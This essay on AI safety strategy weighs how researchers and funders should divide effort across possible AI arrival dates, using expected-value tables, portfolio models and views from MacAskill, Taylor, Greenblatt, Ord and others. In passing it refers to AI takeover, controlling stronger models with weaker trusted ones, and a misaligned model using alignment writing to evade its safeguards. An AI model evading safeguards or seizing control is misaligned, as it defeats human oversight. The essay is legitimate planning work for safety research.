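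Finally, Delaney suggests that the very best futures may be easier to reach if society has more time to prepare, although autocracies are more likely to lead AI development if it arrives late. Greenblatt says this is the counterargument he has most sympathy for. It depends on two claims: that a large share of the work should go towards better futures, and that such work has more leverage when AI comes late. He currently rejects both but is very uncertain.

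### MacAskill and Taylor's estimates

MacAskill and Taylor separate two ways of improving the long-run future. One is to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. The other is to make the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. They give the formula in Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter edition of their note. In slightly simpler notation, for a given arrival date it is

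$$\Delta EV = (P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

*P* is the probability of avoiding AI takeover, and *K* is the value of the future if humanity avoids it, on a scale from 0 (a future after takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). The subscript *b* means by default, and *x* means after the best use of your resources. MacAskill and Taylor call the first term takeover impact and the second trajectory impact.

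People who argue that short timelines have more leverage usually compare only how much risk they could remove for each arrival date. MacAskill and Taylor point out that the same reduction in risk is worth more on dates when the future it saves would be better. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 80% and the future would then be worth 0.25. Raising the chance to 82% gains 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005. Raising the value to 0.27 instead gains 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016.

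In the three scenarios, AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, a leading American company almost certainly automates it first, in a world much like today's. There are no binding international agreements, and AI capabilities jump suddenly. The AI safety community is rich but can't spend most of its money in time. By 2035, AI has had a decade to spread through the economy, China has a substantial chance of being ahead, and progress after automation is probably slower. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is slower still, and people may be able to put large amounts of human-level AI labour to work on safety.

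Each of them multiplied four probabilities to estimate *K* by default. Every row in the table assumes that humanity has avoided takeover and that the rows above went well.

| Probability | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
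| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Those people reflect well and can cooperate with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Published value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Taylor's reasoning for that row shows why the middle date does best. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of a decisive lead over other countries, and a 22% risk of a coup if it gets one. She gives China a 10% chance of a decisive lead, and a 50% risk of extreme concentration if it gets one. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%. For 2035, the American part falls from about 19% to 5.5%, but the Chinese part rises from 5% to 15%. For 2045, the Chinese part alone is 25%.

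Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not the 0.14 printed in the note. Correcting this would cut the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 1.93 to about 1.75, but 2035 would still rank first.

Suppose you could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point if AI arrived in 2035. Your leverage would be higher in 2027 only if you could reduce the risk that year by more than 1.29 points using Taylor's figures (0.27/0.21), or 1.54 points using MacAskill's (0.068/0.044). These thresholds don't account for how likely each date is. With the probabilities in the three-date example, 0.3 for 2027 and 0.4 for 2035, the thresholds for betting on 2027 rise to about 1.7 and 2.1 points. If you think 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, they fall to about 0.65 and 0.77.

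MacAskill's figures are about a fifth of Taylor's for 2027 and a quarter for 2035, mainly because he is much less confident that people with good values will have power. This makes little difference to the choice of date, because a factor that lowers the figures for every date by the same proportion cancels out of the ratio between them.

Most of 2035's advantage over 2027 comes from the rows on values and reflection, which are the hardest to estimate. Taylor calls her numbers for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection. If 2027 scored as well as 2035 on those two rows, the ratios would fall to about 1.04 and 1.06.

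The ratios also depend on the assumption that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible one. MacAskill and Taylor call their simplifying assumptions too strong. If every future without takeover were instead worth at least half as much as the best one, I calculate that the ratios would be about 1.05 and 1.02, and a planner could almost ignore them.

### Different dates for different work

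MacAskill and Taylor don't estimate how much takeover risk people could remove for each arrival date, although their advice depends on it. They expect more opportunities to reduce the risk if arrival is early, because there is more risk to remove and governments and other funders will have done less about it. A later arrival gives the safety community time to grow, start large projects and perhaps use AI workers, which would be much easier to add in large numbers than human workers.

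They think researchers and policymakers who already know the field well could plausibly reduce risk by a large enough extra amount in 2027 to pass the threshold, so they advise those people to focus on short timelines. They advise funders to focus closer to 2035. In 2027, skilled people will probably be scarcer than money, and it seems hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well with so little time to start projects and train staff.

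People trying to improve how well the future goes if AI doesn't take over should focus on dates more than ten years away, such as 2045. Their work matters only if humanity avoids takeover, which MacAskill and Taylor think is more likely if AI arrives late. By then, more people will have worked on preventing takeover. Slower progress should also help, because many safety methods use weaker, trusted models to control stronger ones, and a sudden jump in capabilities makes those methods less effective. However, today's models learn from human writing and may be unusually safe, so a later kind of AI could be less safe.

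This last piece of advice is the most tentative. MacAskill and Taylor don't know whether people could improve the future more if AI arrives early or late. Researchers will understand the problems better in 2045, but the safety community will probably have less influence over whoever is building AI. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 70% in 2027 and 90% in 2045 (both numbers are invented). If people could improve the future only three-quarters as much in 2045 as in 2027, the later date would lose its advantage.

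MacAskill and Taylor warn against relying on their ranking. They say that a slightly different model, or estimates made on a different day, could easily lead them to rank the 2027 future highest. They first expected later arrival to produce better futures, because early arrival seemed so chaotic, but became much less sure once they considered how much more likely later arrival would make a Chinese lead. They think their main contribution is the idea that planners should count the value of the future they are saving.

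### How much does a hedger give up?

Delaney thinks the reasons for early dates are a bit stronger overall and tentatively suggests aiming at the 30th percentile of one's timeline. The year therefore depends on the person's forecast. Greenblatt put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, so under this rule he would aim for around 2029. Ord gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance within five years and has a median of 2038, so his 30th percentile is between 2031 and 2038. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and says that, in theory, people should weigh their impact across all dates.

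An earlier post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, also found the case for short timelines moderately stronger, mainly because they are neglected. It made a possible exception for very young or inexperienced people, and some readers of the draft disagreed with its conclusion. Together, these judgements modestly favour early dates, especially for experienced people working directly on takeover risk. But they aren't fully independent. Delaney commented on drafts of MacAskill and Taylor's note and cites it in his post, and all the writers weigh much the same considerations.

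None of this identifies one best date for everyone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also gives arguments for prioritising short timelines and against giving them too much weight. It doesn't choose a side, and recommends actions that are valuable across scenarios. The disagreement alone doesn't justify that recommendation, because actions that help in every scenario might help very little in each.

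MacAskill and Taylor's numbers strengthen the case for a bet on 2035. If the payoffs in the three-date example measure reductions in takeover risk, each can be multiplied by the value of the future on that date, with 2027 set to 1. With Taylor's published figures, the bet on 2035 rises from 4.6 to 5.6 and the robust choice from 6 to 6.1. With MacAskill's, the bet is worth 6.8 and the robust choice 7.3. The robust choice is still ahead, but by much less than before, and a robust choice worth 5 on every date would now be worth less than the bet.

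Uncertainty about leverage reduces what the hedger gives up. Suppose a funder working with the original payoffs believes that the right specialised choice would do 20 units of good instead of 10 for one of two arrival dates, 2027 or 2035, and thinks each is equally likely to be that date. If they knew which it was, they would bet on it, expecting 6.7 units for 2027 or 8.6 for 2035, an average of 7.65. Without knowing, their best bet is 2035, with an expected 6.6 units. A robust choice worth 6 therefore gives up 0.6 units compared with the best bet available. The rest of the gap from 7.65, 1.05 units, is lost to anyone who doesn't know where the leverage is, whether or not they hedge. This assumes the funder's estimates are unbiased, and errors in them could change the comparison again.

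A researcher who has good reason to think they could do several times as much in 2027, however, may lose a lot by hedging. One reader of Delaney's post suggested finding such cases with a table that rates the leverage of specific projects as high, medium or low under each timeline. That would probably be more useful than another general argument about dates, because projects can differ by far more than a factor of 1.29 or 1.54. Ord, who thinks slow projects can be worth the risk of finishing too late, imagines one that would do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative.

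## Does the objection apply to one person, one funder or the whole field?

The payoffs in the three-date example assume constant returns. That is roughly right for one researcher choosing a job, because one more person hardly changes how crowded a line of work is. It is much less likely to be right for a whole field, or for a foundation that funds much of it, because the first people to work on a problem usually take the easiest and most useful tasks. When returns diminish in this way, a field can do best by splitting its effort among several dates, even though each person in it does best by working on one.

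### How should a field divide its effort?

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2017), then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for a portfolio in a talk to effective altruists. He described four scenarios, with transformative AI up to 10, 10 to 25, 25 to 60 or more than 60 years away, and said that each calls for different work. If AI was imminent, it was too late to start a PhD, but people who already had influence might be able to use it. If AI was more than 60 years away, nobody could predict the problems in detail, so it made more sense to build institutions that would help future generations solve them.

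Cotton-Barratt called work that is "generically good" on all timelines a bad strategy, because people who think about AI only in the abstract may miss the best opportunities. For short timelines, he suggested finding people who might soon have influence and asking them what help they need. His argument is a good reason to look for projects with a particular timeline in mind, but a weaker reason to reject robust projects, because a project found this way could still be useful on every timeline.

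He also warned against naively backing the scenario with the highest product of probability and leverage. Leverage differs from person to person, and it falls as other people take the best opportunities. He wanted the community to discuss the probability of each scenario, its leverage and how quickly returns diminish, and then work out an ideal portfolio together.

That can be written as an allocation problem. Suppose a field has a fixed amount of effort *B*. For each date *i*, let *p*<sub>i</sub> be its probability, *L*<sub>i</sub> the leverage of work aimed at it and *x*<sub>i</sub> the effort it receives, and let the function *f* turn effort into results. The field should choose the *x*<sub>i</sub> to

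$$\text{maximise } \sum_i p_i L_i f(x_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i = B$$

The field should move a worker to preparing for a different date if the worker would add more there. It can stop moving people once *p*<sub>i</sub>*L*<sub>i</sub>*f*′(*x*<sub>i</sub>), the expected gain from a little more effort, is the same for every date that gets any effort.

With constant returns, *f*′ never changes, so moving workers never evens out the gains. All the effort goes to the date with the highest product of probability and leverage, since a split can't beat its best part. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of effort on a date adds the same amount of good. Then *f*′(*x*) is proportional to 1/*x*, and the gains are equal when

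$$x_i = B \times \frac{p_i L_i}{\sum_j p_j L_j}$$

Each date therefore gets effort in proportion to its probability times its leverage. In the three-date example, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If the leverage is 2 for 2027 and 1 for the other dates, the products are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. These add up to 1.3, so the dates get about 46%, 31% and 23% of the effort.

To compare this split with a concentrated bet, suppose a field has 100 workers, and *x* workers preparing for a date produce log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *x*) units of good, multiplied by the leverage. The 1 makes the output zero when there are zero workers, and it hardly changes the best shares. Suppose also that work for one date is useless for the others.

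| Workers on 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | AI in 2027 | AI in 2035 | AI in 2045 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 | 6.7 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Equal thirds | 10.2 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| 46 / 31 / 23 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 6.7 |

For every date, some concentrated bet does better than the 46/31/23 split. The split still has the highest expected value, about two-thirds higher than that of the best concentrated bet. The first 46 workers assigned to 2027 achieve 11.1 of the 13.3 units that all 100 would achieve there, so the field loses little by sending the other 54 elsewhere.

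The equal split is only 0.1 behind the best one, although it ignores both probability and leverage. So a field can get most of the benefit of splitting without precise estimates. It mainly has to avoid leaving a plausible date with almost nobody working on it.

Timeline-robust work can have a share too. Suppose robust projects have a leverage of 0.6 on every date. They pay off whenever AI arrives, so their probability is 1 and their probability times leverage is 0.6, the same as for 2027. If they have their own logarithmic returns, the best shares become about 32% for robust work, 32% for 2027, 21% for 2035 and 16% for 2045, and the expected value rises to 9.0. A field that did only robust work would achieve 4.0. The objection is therefore right about that field, but it doesn't follow that nobody should do robust work. Part of the rise to 9.0 comes from assuming that robust projects open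 up a new set of problems. The gain would be smaller if they competed for the same problems as the specialised work.

### How quickly do returns diminish?

Cotton-Barratt has also given a theoretical reason to expect roughly logarithmic returns in research. Suppose a field has many separate problems, some of which take a day to solve and others decades, with roughly equal numbers at each order of magnitude of difficulty. Suppose also that the hard problems are no more valuable on average than the easy ones. If researchers solve the easiest first, each doubling of their total effort yields roughly the same benefit. In another essay in the series, Cotton-Barratt argued that the expected benefit of working on a single problem of unknown difficulty should often follow the same pattern.

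Logarithmic returns are a rough approximation even in simple models. In one of his simulations, a field worked in parallel on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. Extra effort did about 70% as much good after 2,000 units of work as after 1,000, whereas logarithmic returns would imply half as much. If returns diminish more slowly, the best split leans further towards the date with the highest product. With square-root returns, for example, the shares for 2027, 2035 and 2045 would be 59%, 26% and 15% instead of 46%, 31% and 23%.

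Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and where one discovery is worth far more than the rest. The first exception may well apply to dates that few people have worked on. Outside AI safety, there is evidence that research gets harder as it goes on. According to NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*, it takes about 18 times as much research effort as in 1971 to keep computer chips improving at their usual exponential rate. But that finding covers decades of work in a mature industry, so it is little help in estimating how much less a tenth safety team would achieve than a second.

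Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used logarithmic returns to compare AI arriving "soon" (within 20 years) with AI arriving "later" (in the five decades after that). The value of a little extra work on the soon problem, relative to the later one, is

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

Here *p* is the probability of facing the problem, *n* is how relevant today's work will be to it, and *r* is the total work it will have received by its deadline. Researchers at his institute estimated each ratio, and their median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 make extra work on the soon problem about 3.3 times as valuable as extra work on the later one. They thought AI was much less likely to come soon than later, but they expected the later problem to eventually receive ten times as much work.

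Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1% boost to the effort so far is still a 1% boost at the deadline. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much, giving a ratio of 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favours work on later AI. He thought the truth probably lay between the two models.

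Those estimates are now eleven years old, and few forecasters today would give AI before 2035 such low odds. The researchers also disagreed widely. In the first model, combining the lowest estimate of each ratio gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. The formula is still useful because it shows that the crowding on a date depends on all the work it will have received by its deadline, not on how many people are working on it now.

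Cotton-Barratt concluded that both problems deserved attention. He favoured a portfolio of separate efforts over a single robust strategy meant to handle both well. He stated this preference before comparing the two approaches in detail, though, and the models he used don't compare them.

### Why one person should usually specialise

Landsburg's argument against splitting donations applies to a donor whose gifts are small compared with the charities. He asks someone who plans to give $100 to CARE today and $100 to the American Cancer Society tomorrow whether they would skip CARE if they learned that a stranger had just given it $100. They probably wouldn't, so Landsburg argues that their own $100 gift to CARE is no reason to switch to the American Cancer Society the next day.

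*The one charity theorem* gives a short proof that a small donor does the most good by giving everything to one charity. If the total good is a smooth function of what each charity receives, then that function is almost a straight line over a small enough gift, and each dollar does the most good at the charity where the line is steepest. The proof still holds if returns diminish over millions of dollars, as long as they barely change over the donor's own gift.

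Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, agrees that in simple cases a donor maximises expected utility by giving to one charity. He also rejects risk aversion as a reason to split donations when the choice affects other people's welfare. In more realistic cases he finds several possible reasons to give to more than one charity, but he thinks the most persuasive apply to large grant-making institutions, not typical individual donors.

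A single safety researcher is in much the same position as the small donor. Suppose the field has 100 workers and has put 70 on 2027, 20 on 2035 and 10 on 2045, when the best split would be 46, 31 and 23. With the same probabilities and leverage as before, one more worker would add about 0.012 units of expected value on 2027, 0.027 on 2035 and 0.038 on 2045. The newcomer should therefore work full-time on 2045. Probability times leverage is lowest for that date, but so few people are working on it that one more would add about three times as much value there as on 2027.

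Splitting the week among the dates would do less good than this, and the real loss would be greater than calculated, since people usually get better at a job by doing it full-time. If each newcomer reasons in the same way and can see what the others have chosen, the field moves towards the best split. The first five newcomers should work on 2045 and the sixth on 2035. The field can then be diversified even if each person works on only one date.

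Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* describes the same process among donors. If everyone gives to the charity that does the most good, it eventually has no room for more money, and later donors give to the next-best one. Cotton-Barratt also thinks that, in theory, a community would reach the right allocation if everyone did the analysis properly for themselves and kept updating it as others acted.

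2045 is still the newcomer's best choice of the three dates, even though there is a 70% chance that AI won't arrive then. The newcomer could also choose robust work instead of a specialised project. One more person may do the most good there if robust work is the most neglected line, or if they would be especially good at it. But if most people follow the advice to prefer robust work, it will become crowded too.

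Today's numbers alone aren't enough to find the gap. If another 60 people will join the work on AI arriving in 2045 before then, extra general-purpose work on that date is worth only half as much as extra work on 2027. The case for starting now is then much stronger for work that later recruits can't do, such as founding the organisations that will train them.

### Differences between people

People differ in which dates they can help with, and this can matter more than which dates the field neglects. Delaney says that people at leading AI developers and in key government roles should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree about when AI will arrive. In the example, the field already has too many people working on 2027. Even so, someone at an AI company who is five times as productive as a newcomer on 2027 would add about 0.06 units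 there, more than the 0.038 a newcomer would add on 2045.

Cotton-Barratt illustrates the same idea of comparative advantage with Harry Potter and his friends dividing up three tasks. Hermione is the best at all of them, but she can't do everything, so the others should do the tasks where they are least far behind her. Cotton-Barratt asks people to consider how the community deviates from the ideal portfolio and which gaps they are well placed to fill. He thinks most projects should have one main scenario in mind, because this forces the people running them to be concrete.

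He adds that a project for one scenario shouldn't do harm in the others. If AI were certain to arrive in five years, someone might want to tell everyone to panic, though he doubts this would help even then. But if it took 25 years, people would remember the false alarm and pay less attention to the next warning. An individual can plan for one date and leave the others to other people, but only if their own work doesn't make those people's work harder.

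Delaney lists earlier work on the question, including a post by Simeon Campos on how AI governance strategies should differ depending on whether AGI arrives before or after 2030. A commenter complained that people talk as if they had a single timeline, when a two-year shift in someone's median changes their probability of AGI by any given year by only a few percentage points. The commenter preferred to ask which strategies would have helped if AGI arrived in, say, 2030.

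Campos accepted this for the movement as a whole. Although his own timelines were fairly short, he wanted funders to hedge for long ones, for example by supporting AI safety work in China. He thought large actors should keep their whole probability distribution in mind. But he considered it "too expensive" for individuals, and even organisations, to plan for a distribution, and suggested they aim to have solved their part of the problem by a particular year.

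His reason is the difficulty of planning, which is separate from the point about small contributions. It seems strongest for day-to-day work, since a team can't easily run a project with three different deadlines. It is weaker for the initial choice of project, because someone can compare a few dates once, choose one and plan as if it were correct without believing it.

### What a large funder should do

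A funder that pays for a large part of the field can't treat returns as constant. Suppose it can hire 30 more people when the field stands at 70, 20 and 10. If it puts all 30 on 2045, where the first new worker would add the most, it gains 0.57 units. If it hires 14 for 2035 and 16 for 2045, it gains 0.68.

The funder hires nobody for 2027, although it thinks work on 2027 has the highest product of probability and leverage. It is filling gaps in a portfolio that other people started, though an outsider who saw only these grants might think it believes in long timelines. If it instead split its own budget by the ideal shares of 46%, 31% and 23%, it would add about 14 people to the most crowded date. The field as a whole should diversify its effort, but each funder's grants can be quite lopsided.

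This gives funders a practical reason to find out what everyone else is doing, and the analysis of effort by timeline that Delaney wants would help them. Victoria Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, recommends looking for a different kind of gap, in the assumptions researchers make about future AI systems. She considers a line of research worthwhile if it helps to cover the reasonable assumptions. Her example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose controversial work relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. But a neglected date or assumption deserves more effort only if it is likely enough, and work on it useful enough, for that effort to do more good there than elsewhere.

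Large funders can also choose when to spend. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models this choice with diminishing returns, and finds that strategies that work in a wide variety of worlds support a higher rate of spending. But the model represents research by others poorly, which is a particular problem for long timelines, and it assumes that returns diminish in the same way at all times. Both limitations affect the size of the gap for a late date, so the finding is more useful as a warning against holding back too much money than as a guide to how much to spend on each date.

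### When concentration wins after all

Splitting effort works badly when the first workers on a project achieve very little. A new research group needs managers, computing power and enough people to cover the necessary skills before it produces much, and a policy campaign may achieve nothing until it is large enough for politicians to notice. Until a project reaches that size, each new worker adds more than the last, because each makes the others more productive.

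Suppose work on a date achieves nothing with fewer than 40 workers and follows the same logarithmic formula from 40 upwards. With 46, 31 and 23 workers, only the effort for 2027 is large enough, and the expected value of the split falls from 6.7 to 3.3, below the 4.0 from putting all 100 workers on 2027. The best option is to drop 2045 and put 60 workers on 2027 and 40 on 2035, which is worth 5.7. If each date needed at least 60 workers, the field would have enough for only one date, and putting everyone on 2027 would be best.

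So the case for a portfolio depends on both the size of the field and the shape of the returns. A field of 1,000 people could easily pass either threshold for all three dates. A small community, or a small funder starting new organisations, may have to choose one date and prepare for it properly.

Grant paperwork is a more familiar fixed cost, but a minor one here. Giving Evidence's *Why Fewer Is More in Charitable Giving* (2012) reports that charities spend a median of 12 hours applying for and reporting on a $10,000 grant, and 27 hours on a $100,000 grant. Raising $100,000 through ten $10,000 grants therefore takes 120 hours instead of 27. At $50 an hour, the extra 93 hours would cost about $4,650, less than 5% of the money raised. This is a good reason to avoid very small grants, but it shouldn't stop a foundation with millions of dollars from funding projects for several timelines.

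A lack of coordination can also make the field's portfolio worse. Newcomers can each fill the largest gap only if they can see what earlier ones chose. If 30 people read the same article about the neglect of long timelines and all start PhDs aimed at 2045, none of them can see the others' choices until it is hard to change course. Together they gain the field 0.57 units, the same as a careless funder would, and less than the 0.68 they would have gained by splitting between 2035 and 2045. The mistake is still fairly mild, because they would have gained only 0.31 by all following the existing crowd into work on 2027.

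Public information about who is working on what would help, and so would a funder that could see all 30 applications. Krakovna mentions filtering grant proposals for quality and then choosing among them by lottery, to keep research varied. People who can't see one another's choices could also choose at random. If none of the 30 had a particular advantage on either date and each tossed a coin to choose between 2035 and 2045, the field would gain about 0.68 units on average, almost exactly what a perfectly informed funder could achieve.

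## How much does work aimed at one date help if AI arrives at another?

In the calculations so far, work aimed at the wrong date is worth little or nothing. In the three-date example, a specialised choice falls from 10 units of good to 1 if AI arrives on another date, and the imaginary field of 100 workers gets nothing from work aimed at the wrong date. Many real projects would keep more of their value. A researcher who spends 2027 learning how to catch a deceptive AI system will still have most of that skill in 2035, though the systems will have changed.

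Transfer is the share of its value that work aimed at one date keeps if AI arrives at another. In the three-date example, it is 10%. Much of the dispute about robust choices depends on this number, because higher transfer raises the value of a bet on one date without changing the value of the robust choice.

### How much transfer does a bet need?

If a specialised choice achieves *w* units on each date it wasn't designed for, the bet on 2035 has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6*w*. This exceeds the robust choice's 6 when *w* is above about 3.3, a third of what the bet achieves if AI does arrive in 2035. The bets on 2027 and 2045 are less likely to be right, so they beat the robust choice only when *w* is above about 4.3.

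| Payoff on other dates | Bet on 2027 or 2045 | Bet on 2035 | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 6 |
| 3.3 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 4.3 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 6 |

In general, if the bet achieves *s* on its own date, that date has probability *p*, and the robust choice achieves *r* on every date, the bet is better when its transfer *t* satisfies

$$t > \frac{r - ps}{s(1-p)}$$

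The threshold depends heavily on how good the robust choice is. The bet on 2035 beats a robust choice worth 5 if transfer exceeds 17%, and beats one worth 8 only if transfer exceeds 67%.

High transfer weakens the case for robust choices, but it also makes betting on one date less risky. With 50% transfer, the bet on 2035 achieves 10 units if AI arrives then and 5 otherwise, while the robust choice achieves 6 either way. The bettor risks losing 1 unit for the chance of gaining 4. Such a bet is itself fairly robust, so one person might describe the project as a bet on 2035 and another might recommend it as useful on every timeline, with little disagreement between them.

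### Does early work carry over better than late work?

Greenblatt thinks work aimed at short timelines carries over better than work aimed at long ones, and Delaney thinks the same about switching plans. Both are well informed, but neither gives a figure or goes through a list of projects, so the claim rests on their judgement.

Forethought suggests that direct work on short timelines could still help if AI takes longer, because it builds a research community whose members can turn to other problems, even though the tools they built for the models of 2027 may be useless by then. Work aimed at 2045 often has no similar benefit if AI arrives sooner. For example, a school pupil who first hears about AI safety this year can't do much about it next year.

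If Greenblatt is right, work loses less value when AI arrives later than planned than when it arrives earlier. For example, it might keep half its value in the first case but only a tenth in the second. This asymmetry favours aiming work at an early date, even when leverage is the same on every date.

| Choice | AI in 2027 | AI in 2035 | AI in 2045 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised for 2027 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 6.5 |
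| Specialised for 2035 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Specialised for 2045 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 3.7 |
| Timeline-robust | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The bet on 2027 now beats both the robust choice and the bet on 2035, although 2035 is still the most likely date.

Assuming that early work loses half its value by 2035 and then nothing more for ten years is generous, though. If its value halves at regular intervals instead, the bet on 2027 matches the robust choice only if each halving takes a little over nine years. If the value halves every three years, the bet is worth 3.7, as in the original example.

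Some safety advice goes out of date much faster than that. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, gave Wiblin an example from the previous two or three years. People used to favour adding alignment research to pretraining data, the text from which a language model first learns, to make the model better at helping with such research. Shah says many would now filter that material out, partly because it could teach a model to play a malicious AI, and partly because a misaligned model could use it to evade its safeguards.

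A company that had followed the old advice might have made its later models less safe, so the transfer here was negative. Shah chose the example to argue against binding commitments, so it doesn't show how often advice reverses. But it fits the idea that people carry over to a different timeline better than their products do. The researchers could change their minds, but a model already trained on the old advice would have needed retraining.

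A LessWrong commenter replying to Greenblatt argued that short timelines can do a more serious kind of harm. In this commenter's view, Anthropic and other companies reason that powerful AI could come soon, so they should work out safety at the frontier, and they then push the frontier forward. A second commenter objected that AGI companies exist to build AGI and would do it whatever their justifications. A third pointed out that individual employees still choose to work there, and that other people support or fund these companies in the hope of reducing risk.

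If a bet on 2027 did 2 units of harm when AI arrived on any of the other dates, its expected value would be 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6. The complaint applies to one strategy, building frontier models in order to make them safe, and has little bearing on a team that studies how to monitor them. But Greenblatt meant his claim to hold across most areas, so an exception this large matters. He does say people working on short timelines shouldn't neglect the downsides if AI comes late.

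The same problem could also arise on a smaller scale. Ord advises people who take long timelines seriously to be less willing to compromise their values to please current company and government leaders, and to avoid statements that would discredit them if AI took decades. An advocate betting on AI arriving in 2027 has less reason to follow either piece of advice.

### Can slow work help if AI arrives early?

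In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives examples of work that can do a great deal of good, but only after some years. They include building a new research field, organisation or social movement, doing foundational research, and teaching promising students about AI safety and governance. He also lists writing a book, taking a PhD, switching careers and rising to a senior post in government. He thinks quicker options would do more good than most of these over the next three years.

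Projects vary a lot in how much they would achieve if AI arrived before they were finished. A half-written book does almost nothing, while a doctoral student may or may not publish something valuable in the second year. A field that is still growing can be quite useful, because its first members can already give advice. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

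Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that foundational research could keep much of its value even if AI arrives before it is finished. He has in mind subjects such as decision theory and agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed agents reason and choose), which might take human researchers decades to make practical. This looks like one of the kinds of work that would lose the most value if AI arrived early, since an unfinished theory rarely protects anyone. But AI systems will probably then take over a lot of alignment research, and somebody will have to tell them what to work on. A partly developed research programme could guide that work. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which directions are promising.

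One commenter accepted that half a paper is better than none but guessed that short timelines still make such work about ten times less useful. That matches the 10% transfer in the original three-date example, where a bet on 2045 would need 43% transfer to match the robust choice. Nesov doesn't offer a number. The commenter also objected that work on theory takes time away from monitoring and policy, and that if the theory is wrong, handing it to AI systems could entrench the mistake.

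The commenters also disagreed about whether anyone would use the unfinished work. One thought AI companies would direct their automated researchers only towards ideas that the companies' leaders respected, so human researchers should put more effort into establishing credibility. Another replied that the leaders' opinions hardly mattered as long as one top company sold access to its best models, because outsiders could then direct the research themselves. But the companies own most of the computing power, and others expected them to keep more of it, and perhaps their best models, for their own use. The AI doing the research might also be misaligned, in which case its results might be worthless or harmful.

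Researchers can plan their work so that more of it stays useful if AI arrives earlier or later than they expected. One commenter suggested that if AI systems will soon take over, the most important things to produce now are ways of verifying an approach and evidence about whether it can work. A theorist who spends a month writing down how to tell a good answer from a bad one may lose little if AI comes late, and could leave something much more usable if it comes early.

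A stronger version of Nesov's idea would be to leave most safety research until the last stage, when researchers can study the systems that matter and have AI to help them. Steven Byrnes criticises this in *“Endgame Safety” for AGI*. He accepts that some work has to wait, since nobody can check an AGI's source code for bugs before the code exists. But he expects researchers to be desperately short of time then, because if they don't deploy an AGI soon, somebody less careful probably will.

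Byrnes thinks extra staff won't make up for the lost years. New concepts take years to develop and longer to win acceptance, and complex safety tools need repeated rounds of building and testing. Hiring hundreds of people in a hurry will bring in many who lack the right skills. Researchers might also discover too late that the whole approach to AGI is unsafe. With earlier hints, they could have steered development in another direction.

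AI systems that do research might relax some of these limits, but not all. A thousand copies of an AI system could perhaps finish a theory in a month, yet governments and companies might still take years to understand and accept it. Byrnes's argument is therefore a good reason to start slow work now in case AI comes late, but a much weaker reason to think that work would help if AI arrives in 2027. His argument also limits Greenblatt's claim, because a team that has prepared for 2027 can turn to slower problems afterwards but can't recover the years it could have spent on them.

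### Is most useful work the same on every date?

Miles Brundage, who then worked on AI policy at OpenAI, made the boldest claim for robust work. In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022), he argued that most of the actions people need to take depend little on timelines. His examples included better norms for publishing AI research, more rigorous risk assessment, coordination among the companies building powerful AI, getting competent people into companies and governments, starting serious regulation, and basic safety and policy research.

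If Brundage is right, the same work would be best for most arrival dates, and the objection to robust choices fails at its first premise. His evidence is mostly that, in about a decade of AI policy work, he had seen few cases where more confidence about timelines would have helped much. He called this reason perhaps the least compelling of those he gave. He also made an exception for extremes such as one year versus 100 years. AI arriving in 2027 is now close to the short extreme, so his claim covers less of the range of timelines than it did when he wrote.

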